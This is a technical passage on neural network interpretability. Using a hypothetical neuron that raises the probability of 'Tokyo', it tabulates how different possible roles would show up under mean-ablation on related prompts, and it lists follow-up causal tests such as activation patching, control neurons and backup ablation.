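Suppose a neuron is highly active on the prompt "The capital of Japan is" and has a straight response curve for "Tokyo" with a slope of 0.02. At least five mechanisms could produce that curve. They differ in how replacing the neuron's activation with its average should affect the right answer on other prompts.

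| Possible role of the neuron | Capital of Japan | Capital of France | Currency of Japan | Host city of the 2020 Olympics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the capital of Japan | Less likely | No change | No change | No change |
| Promotes capital cities when a question asks for one | Less likely | Less likely | No change | No change |
| Identifies Japan | Less likely | No change | Less likely | No change |
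| Promotes the word "Tokyo" | Less likely | No change | No change | Less likely |
| Suppresses common words such as "the" | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely |

"No change" means a change no larger than replacing a typical neuron would cause. The response curve covers only the first column, which is the same for every row. Real neurons may combine several of these roles.

Further evidence would be needed to turn the best-fitting row into an account of how the model works:

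- The effect should appear with activations from real prompts. Giving the neuron its activation from the question about France should make "Tokyo" less likely, and if the neuron carries the identity of the country it should also make "Paris" more likely.
- It should survive rewording, synonyms and, where the model can answer them, reversed questions.
- Neurons with similar activations and slopes but a different supposed role should not have the same effect.
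- Holding later blocks fixed should show how much of the effect is direct. For the indirect part, the experimenter should be able to name the later neurons or attention heads that respond, and block the effect by holding them fixed.
- Removing the neuron together with any backups should remove the behaviour, and restoring it should bring the behaviour back.

None of these tests requires a straight response curve, although a nearly linear response makes it easier to shortlist neurons for them.
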